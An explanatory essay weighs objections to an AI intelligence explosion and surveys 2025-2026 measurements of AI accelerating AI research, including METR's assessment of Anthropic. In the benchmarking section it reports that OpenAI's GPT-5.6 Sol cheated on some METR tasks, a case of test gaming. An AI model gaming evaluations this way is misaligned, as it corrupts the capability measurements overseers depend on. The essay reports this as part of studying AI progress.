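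Kelly also asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum level of intelligence. Cegłowski, though a sceptic himself, had a good answer. Before the industrial age, someone who met a cheetah might have thought nothing could go faster. Evolution had no direct path to a motorcycle, but it produced people, who built one. He thought intelligence probably has some natural limit, but that we have no reason to assume we are near it.

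Kelly's statement that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in machine intelligence, by any measure, has aged worse than the rest of his essay. METR's time horizons, which Tadepalli used to estimate progress in capability, have doubled every few months. Task length may be a poor measure of intelligence, but these horizons have certainly grown exponentially.

Kelly had a better point about the effort progress requires. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence of exponential AI, Kurzweil replied that each further level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. Kelly took this to mean that the effort was growing exponentially while the results rose one step at a time.

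In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad made the same argument with data. He cited a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but it would be odd to say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

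However, whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the ratio of their scores. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that showed consistent exponential growth, and said that nobody had yet done so. Time horizons are now a reasonable candidate, but Tadepalli attributes only about 46% of their growth to better software and the rest to the use of more computing power. A software explosion would have to happen without more computing power.

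### Harder ideas

Thorstad compared research to fishing in a deep pond. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and bite at anything. The remaining fish are deeper and shrewder, so each catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one.

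The best evidence for this pattern comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, whose second author, Charles Jones, devised the growth model. They divided the growth rate of each technology by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. It fell almost everywhere they looked:

- To keep doubling the density of computer chips every two years, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.
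- For crop yields it fell by about 5% a year.
- Among individual companies it fell in more than 85% of the sample.
- For the American economy as a whole it fell 41-fold from the 1930s, while research effort rose 23-fold.

Thorstad concluded that AI research was unlikely to be an exception. He also argued that replacing humans with machines wouldn't help much, because the ideas are hard for either to find.

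He is right about that, but r already allows for it. An explosion requires each improvement to add more than enough research capacity to find the next one, even if improvements keep getting harder to find.

Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips show that density grew much faster than research effort. Effort rose eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Thorstad dates that rise to the years from 1971 to 2014, and in those 43 years density doubled about 21 times, or once every two years. Each doubling of effort therefore led to about five doublings of density, so r was about 5. Although chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, progress would have accelerated if chips had been able to do all the work of improving themselves, at least until transistors approached the size of atoms.

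This seems paradoxical only because Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. They say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected to the word "harder" for this reason. By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it isn't surprising that this takes more people.

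For AI software, most central estimates of r lie between 0.8 and 2, so an r of 5 for chips doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen. Ideas getting harder to find makes an explosion less certain but doesn't rule one out. In the comments on Riley Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thorstad's paper, one of the paper's defenders conceded that diminishing returns were not a decisive obstacle, since one can always assume faster growth to make up for them, but argued that somebody then has to justify that assumption.

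### The tenth that stays slow

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days. People spend 90 of them reading, thinking and writing code, and the other 10 waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that does the people's work ten times as fast cuts the 90 days to 9, so the project takes 19 days, which is just over five times as fast. An AI that does that work instantly still has to wait 10 days for the experiments, so the project goes ten times as fast, and making the AI even cleverer would not speed it up further.

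Thorstad applied the same arithmetic to algorithms, whose parts may also resist improvement. For example, there may be little left to improve in search algorithms because people have worked on them for so long. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts". If the code that runs on a chip already uses half of its capacity, improvements can at most double its efficiency. AI might improve such parts very quickly and then stall, because the parts it couldn't improve would account for nearly all the remaining computation.

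A tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of AI research into one. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up of a fixed job, but researchers can change the job by redesigning the experiments that require 10 days of waiting. People planned those experiments when researchers were few and had limited time to think. With unlimited time to think, a team might design experiments that take 2 days instead of 10, and the project would then go fifty times as fast.

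AI systems probably can't keep making their experiments more efficient for ever. Once they reach the limit, progress can go no faster, and if each new idea takes more experiments than the last, progress will slow down. Together, this limit and the growing difficulty of finding ideas can therefore end an intelligence explosion that neither would have prevented alone.

Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He said that no mind could cure ageing or make nuclear fusion work just by reading everything and thinking about it, because someone has to do the experiments, and cells take time to grow. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would transform medicine in a week. It applies less to AI research, where nearly all the experiments run on computers and mainly need computing power.

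### Can more thinking make up for less computing power?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ for labour and computing power is above 1, enough research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power caps the pace of progress, however many researchers there are.

Nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 for workers and machinery in American manufacturing. Tom Davidson calculated the implications of such a value in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table uses his formula, which weights labour and computing power equally, to show the pace of progress with different amounts of research labour. It holds computing power fixed and sets today's pace at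 1.

| σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.71 (close to manufacturing) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 316 | None |

If AI research were like manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could not make progress even six times as fast as it is now. Davidson found this implausible. He thought such researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of the process. He saw no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He guessed that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, which would mean that a shortage of computing power matters much more late in an explosion than at the beginning.

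He had other reasons to distrust the figures from manufacturing. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to machinery varied about twofold, whereas in an explosion research labour might grow by a factor of thousands or millions. They also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not cleverer ones. He cited a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the manufacturing data don't measure this effect.

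In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research directly. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted their spending towards computing power. From 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace computing power.

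In a second version, they counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest model, because it may learn little from experiments on far smaller ones. These large experiments had become more expensive as models grew. This time they estimated σ at about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments. In their model, a software explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier to find over time, which they thought fairly implausible.

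Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power most companies used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, a ratio based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant. But the assumption also makes the number of large experiments a company could run constant in their data, and the second estimate is meant to measure the effect of changes in that number. They admit that this estimate could be badly wrong. Both later helped write Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls these earlier findings inconclusive.

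Even a σ of exactly 1 might not be enough for an explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill considered a case in which computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research effort. If computing power stays fixed, better AI increases only the other third, which cuts the effective value of r to about a third of its original value. Their figure of 0.96 for OpenAI would fall to about 0.3, and even their estimate of 1.9 for language models to about 0.6.

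Davidson's best reply is that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Labour and experiments would then grow together, and there would be no reason to cut r. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that the number of such experiments would not grow. Davidson points out that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest models grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, but algorithms kept improving.

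Much depends on whether researchers can discover on small models what will work on large ones. Josephson also treats this as a key point of disagreement in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* The evidence most worrying to believers comes from a study cited by Tadepalli, in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old kinds of model with and without later innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help larger models more contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. If most good ideas help only on ever larger computers, a company that stopped adding computers would soon stop benefiting from new ideas.

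Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less discouraging explanation. Companies had more computing power every year, so they looked for ideas that would use it and had little reason to look for ideas that would help on a fixed number of computers. There may be many ideas of the second kind. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found that earlier analyses had ignored this dependence on scale, but also that some had underestimated how fast software was improving, which made an explosion look less likely than it should have.

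Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, even allowing for this bottleneck. His threshold was high, at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training power in under a year with no new hardware. Tadepalli's model, which produced an explosion in 49% of runs, leaves out computing power for experiments. Including it would lower that share. But the model also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than any human at choosing what to research, and including that would raise the share.

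AI companies could settle much of this debate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the labour or twice the computing power.

For now, the need for computing power is the best objection to a software explosion. It is a much weaker objection to slower explosions, in which AI also designs and builds more computers.

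### A mind on its own

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay called "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet held that most human intelligence is outside our heads, in our civilization, and that our surroundings hold us back rather than our brains. He concluded that a machine with a better brain would face much the same limits as we do.

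History gives this some support. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the ability to solve problems using aids such as tools. Human intelligence has not changed much in a long time, but techne has grown so much that people can now build computers, which even a brilliant person born 20,000 years ago could not have done.

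But brains matter too, since a chimpanzee that grows up in a university town doesn't learn physics. AI systems also have access to much of our civilization, because companies train them on vast amounts of human writing and let them use the same software as human workers. If intelligence is mostly collective, then millions of AI systems that do research and share their results could have a culture of their own. The growth model describes such a population as it grows and doesn't depend on a lone genius. Chollet's argument is much stronger against a single program that makes itself superintelligent over a weekend, the story Cegłowski mocked in his talk.

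Chollet's other arguments annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, though he found some valuable criticism among them. Chollet cited the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats blind search on random problems. Aaronson called this trivial. The problems engineers face are not random, which is why some engineers are better than others. Chollet also argued that extremely intelligent people don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and Aaronson offered von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. Finally, Chollet argued that machines can't recursively improve themselves because humans don't, but humans can't redesign their brains the way AI companies routinely redesign their models.

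Cegłowski's remark about brain surgery fails for a similar reason. An AI system can help train a successor instead of operating on itself. In 2016 he could fairly say that AI was succeeding through huge amounts of data and simple networks, and that nobody could "recursively tweak" a trained network except by training it again on more data. Companies still make better models by retraining, but AI now helps with the work. Whitfill and Wu mention one tiny improvement, made by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%.

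He also described a brilliant roommate who did nothing but smoke and play *World of Warcraft*, to show that intelligent beings don't necessarily want to improve themselves. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require a machine that wants to improve itself, because a company can tell its AI to work on the next model.

Some of Cegłowski's objections are about how much power a superintelligence would have, and have no bearing on whether AI could keep building better AI. He points out that Einstein could not have reasoned a cat into its carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat a population of emus in the 1930s. These examples are reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could do whatever it liked with us, although humans have driven many other bird species to extinction.

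### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad's most general argument is that believers have not given enough evidence for the singularity hypothesis. As he defines it, the hypothesis requires machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until machines are far more intelligent than humans, perhaps by as much as humans are more intelligent than mice. He calls this an extraordinary claim, meaning that it is improbable before considering the evidence, and so thinks it needs extraordinary evidence.

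He has a good example of what can go wrong. A well-known 1960 model of world population, based on accelerating past growth, implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. That year is nearly over, and the population is a little more than eight billion.

Thorstad then examined the evidence Chalmers and Bostrom offered. Chalmers needed to show that more intelligent designers would keep making proportionately more intelligent machines. His main example was Alan Turing, who differed only a little from the average person in design ability but helped to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replied that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and doesn't show what would happen in the hundredth round of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent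 than he was, yet they didn't invent the computer.

Bostrom gave more detail, but Thorstad thought that much of it described ordinary progress. One example was the gain from reading everything people have written, since humanity already has the Library of Congress and is not superintelligent. Bostrom also suggested that AI might leap ahead once a single missing insight was found, which seemed to Thorstad to restate the conclusion.

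He also found a mistake in Bostrom's argument that AI might become easier to improve as it became more intelligent. Bostrom assumed that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but Bloom and colleagues found that the effort had grown eighteen-fold.

Correcting this changes less than Thorstad suggests. Chip density rose about three million-fold over the same period, so the effort needed for each additional unit of density still fell by a factor of more than 150,000. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance would fall slightly more slowly than he assumed, and the result would still be an explosion. Thorstad's stronger criticism of the passage is that Bostrom treated hardware capacity as if it were intelligence. We can't tell how good a machine will be at research from its number of transistors.

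Thorstad was right that neither philosopher had proved his case, and he later became a little more cautious about his own. In 2022 he called the believers' assumptions about growth "implausible" and said it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. In the published version of his paper, Thorstad (2024), he called the assumptions "undersupported" and added that others might disagree.

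One commenter on Harris's summary asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would satisfy him. That was hard to answer in 2022, but researchers have since at least made rough estimates of r and the other relevant quantities. These estimates are too uncertain to justify confidence in an explosion, but they also make a very low probability hard to defend. Believing that an explosion will compress a few years of AI progress into one requires much less evidence than believing that it will leave humans as far behind AI as mice are behind humans.

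None of the objections shows that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and Thorstad says that his don't. The objection that ideas get harder to find comes closest, but it rules out accelerating progress only if r is below 1. The need for experiments and computing power mainly limits speed, and could stretch an explosion from months to years while new chip factories are built. How far AI could improve depends on physical limits, such as the size of an atom, and on how much better algorithms can get. If intelligence has many dimensions, as Kelly argues, AI could quickly get better at improving AI and still be mediocre at much of what people do.

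## What do measurements of AI speeding up AI research show?

Estimates of r, and of how much a shortage of computing power would matter, rely mostly on old or indirect data, such as the records of a chess program or of American factories. AI companies can observe the process directly because they use their models to build the next ones. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, and outside investigators think the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025. The loop that Good described has therefore begun to work, though people still do an important part of it. Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating.

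Much of the early evidence comes from Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, which Newport compared to a car maker warning about its own trucks. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, thought that AI could not yet design its own successor and might never be able to, but that it could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### More code is not more progress

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality.

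Another reason to discount it is that people use more of anything that becomes cheap. If taxis were free, you might take eight times as many, but most of the extra trips would be ones you had been happy to walk. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic had put this work off, and presumably would never have paid anyone four years' wages to do it.

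Writing code is also only part of the job. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined what the eightfold increase implies. Suppose an engineer used to spend half her day writing code and the other half deciding what to write, checking it and talking to colleagues. If each piece of code still needs as much of this other work, even instant coding would only double her output. She could produce eight times as much only if coding used to take up at least seven-eighths of her day, or if each piece of code now needed much less of the other work. AI may be doing some of the planning and checking, which would be a real gain, or people may be giving each piece less thought. Anthropic has already reached a limit like the one Amdahl described, because its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

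Researchers can ask people how much AI helps them instead of counting lines of code, but people are bad at judging this. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, but Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) thought a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

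Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI tools and others without. The tools made them about 20% slower, according to METR (2026), but the developers thought AI had sped them up (*METR’s developer productivity research*, 2026).

The trial is weak evidence about today's tools, which are far better. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. AI probably helped those developers most, so leaving them out would make the benefit look too small. METR considered the data unreliable, but people online reported an 18% gain as its new finding.

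A May 2026 survey (METR 2026) covered AI's effect on the value of people's work as well as its speed. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. Looking back, respondents estimated the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The survey and the trial had different participants, but the contrast is another reason to treat a fourfold gain at Anthropic as an upper estimate.

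### Tests with a score

METR measures AI progress without relying on people's opinions of their own work. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then finds how long a task can be before an AI system fails more than half the time. This length, called the system's time horizon, was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The time horizon's doubling time had fallen from seven months to about four.

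A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can do everything a person does in 12 hours. The human times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come from people new to the project, who are slower than somebody who knows it well. The tasks are also neat and self-contained, and a computer can grade them. AI agents do worse on messier work.

METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. A month later METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR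 didn't consider any of these figures robust. Time horizons showed the exponential trend very clearly, but they can't show whether the newest models have risen above it.

Anthropic has a test that is closer to AI research. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with, so the result doesn't mean Claude can make real training runs 52 times as fast. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, because it shows that AI has become extremely good at a common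 research task when a person has chosen the goal and how to score it.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave its agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The worst plausible result was the weak model's own performance, and the best was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between those two results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. They came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

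The comparison was unequal, because two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours in total. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. This is an important limitation, because the research is meant to find methods that work on such models, and a determined search for a high score can find methods that work only on the test. Even so, the agents ran a research project from first hypothesis to final result, with people choosing only the problem and the scoring.

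### Choosing what to try

If AI can already carry out experiments, progress depends more on choosing the right ones. Anthropic tested how well models make such choices, using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the idea from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

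In all 129 moments, the researcher had made a poor choice, so the result doesn't show that AI has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test is useful for comparing one model with the next, which is mainly how Anthropic presents it.

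*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers a fairer comparison with humans. It is meant to measure research taste, the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but it doesn't test the choice of problems. It consists of eight AI research tasks, none with a solution online. In each task, the model being tested only proposes experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, writes and runs the code. A model can use one high-end AI chip for up to 40 hours.

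Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and had at least two of them attempt each task under the same conditions. They used the best human attempt on each task as their standard. A model counted as twice as efficient if it needed 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

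This result bears on the best objection to a software explosion, the shortage of computing power for experiments. Learning twice as much from each hour of computing helps a researcher as much as having a computer twice as fast. The models' efficiency doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the newer rate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the model's estimate of the chance of an explosion driven by research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

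But when they ignored speed and looked only at the quality of the final results, they found no acceleration. Final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have quickly become faster at matching an expert's result, but the quality of their final results is improving at the same rate as before.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known techniques. None of the human experts' submissions contained an invention either, so the result may reflect the limits of what anyone can do in 40 hours with one chip more than the limits of AI.

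The tasks were also easier to learn from than most real research, since the models could see the score of each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four of the tasks, efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance.

Humans still seem to be better than AI at choosing research problems. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. They estimated that human researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

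### Twice as fast?

Each of these tests measures part of the research process. To learn how much faster the whole process had become, METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, at the company's invitation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their work at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

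The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many AI tests. METR compared how fast the company's score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed since October 2025 (earlier speed = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
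| Including models from other developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. It also saw nothing that would obviously prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year.

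METR's judgement covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. It also quotes METR as saying that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

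Outsiders can check very little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but the removal leaves the public with METR's conclusion about the role of AI and without most of the evidence for it.

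Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research was more modest than its private one. Its August risk report stated that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had already passed that point, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

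The acceleration may also have other explanations. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, noted that OpenAI's scores on the public version of the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. Coding agents were still too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later. If AI assistance had then doubled the speed again, nostalgebraist argued, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

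METR partly agreed with this. It thought that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. But the evidence for the second claim is among the material Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't tell how well it answers nostalgebraist's argument.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by another pseudonymous writer, redraws METR's graph and shows that the scores fit quite well if the first Mythos model was a single large jump and progress after it was 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had rejected the idea that there was only a jump. Both readings include some acceleration, but there is less of it if Mythos was an unusually good model for reasons that won't recur.

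### Why a faster company is not yet an explosion

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve only the algorithms, so those must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
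2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the gain in labour must be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's tenfold figure, although METR's trial showed that such reports can be far from the truth. Cotra's figure supports both sides of the debate. A tenfold gain in research labour would be extraordinary and would mean that AI had become a very good research assistant, but it would also mean that ten times the labour had produced only twice the progress.

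An intelligence explosion requires the speed of progress to keep rising. Suppose a company's models used to gain one point a month on some index and now gain two. If they keep gaining two, the company is twice as fast as before, but there is no explosion. There may well be one if they gain four points a month next year and eight the year after. Measurements up to now would be the same in both cases. Cotra calculated that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration feeds on itself, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement. Both extrapolations assume this feedback, which a sceptic would question.

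Tom Davidson, who studies software explosions, responded more cautiously. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) divided the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He concluded that the first step was much stronger than he had thought. A doubling of speed also showed that a shortage of computing power had not yet held research back as severely as some economists predicted. But the shortage might matter more later, and many new algorithms might work only on ever larger computers. Davidson now expected AI to take over AI research considerably sooner, but was only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop had a little over half the strength it needed to sustain itself, which also suggests that progress can speed up a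 good deal without an explosion.

Favaro and Clark described three possible futures in their report for Anthropic. In the first, the trend stalls because judgement does not improve with scale, or because chips and electricity run short. They thought this unlikely, since none of the trends they measured had yet slowed. Even then, they expected today's models to let a company of 100 people do the work of 1,000. In the second, AI does most of the development and its efficiency gains compound, while people still choose the direction and judge the results. They thought the evidence pointed to this future. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors, the supply of computing power determines how fast AI improves, and people mostly supervise. They were least sure how anyone would keep such systems aligned, because small faults might grow as each model built the next.

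These futures differ mainly in how much of the work people still do. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, so progress could accelerate for years while people still choose the direction.

To show that an explosion is under way, researchers would have to measure the speed of progress over several successive periods and find that it was still rising after allowing for extra chips and staff. Meeting Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" wouldn't show this, because a single doubling in speed could meet it. As Cotra describes the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the company's best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition, and Cotra thinks it already has.

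No AI company has published a series of measurements that would show more than this. METR's comparison covers only two periods, before and after October 2025. Anthropic has internal records that could be used to build a longer series, and other companies presumably do too. dprkay guessed from the published scores that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old speed for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. That pattern would be worrying, but dprkay added that the error bars were very large and that the whole pattern might be noise.

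## Does talk of superintelligence draw attention away from present harms?

The signs that AI is speeding up its own development make an intelligence explosion harder to dismiss, but people could still be giving it too much attention. Floridi and Cegłowski made this complaint when few people outside the technology industry had heard of superintelligence, and by 2023 it had become common. That June, a *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

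The complaint covers three claims. Talk of superintelligence might make the public worry less about fraud, surveillance or discrimination. It might draw money and researchers away from those problems. It might also lead governments to pass laws about machines that don't exist yet rather than those already in use. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a foundation could move its grants, for example, even if public opinion stayed the same.

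So far, experiments have found no consistent effect of talk about superintelligence on public concern about present harms, and American states have passed far more laws about present harms than about future ones. Nobody has good figures on whether such talk draws money away from work on present harms.

### Limited attention

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, gives the fullest account of how the distraction might work. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can consider only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so attention gathers on a few subjects. Many leading figures in AI had just called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority, and Richards and colleagues expected that workers, privacy, cybersecurity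 and biased decision-making would get less attention as a result.

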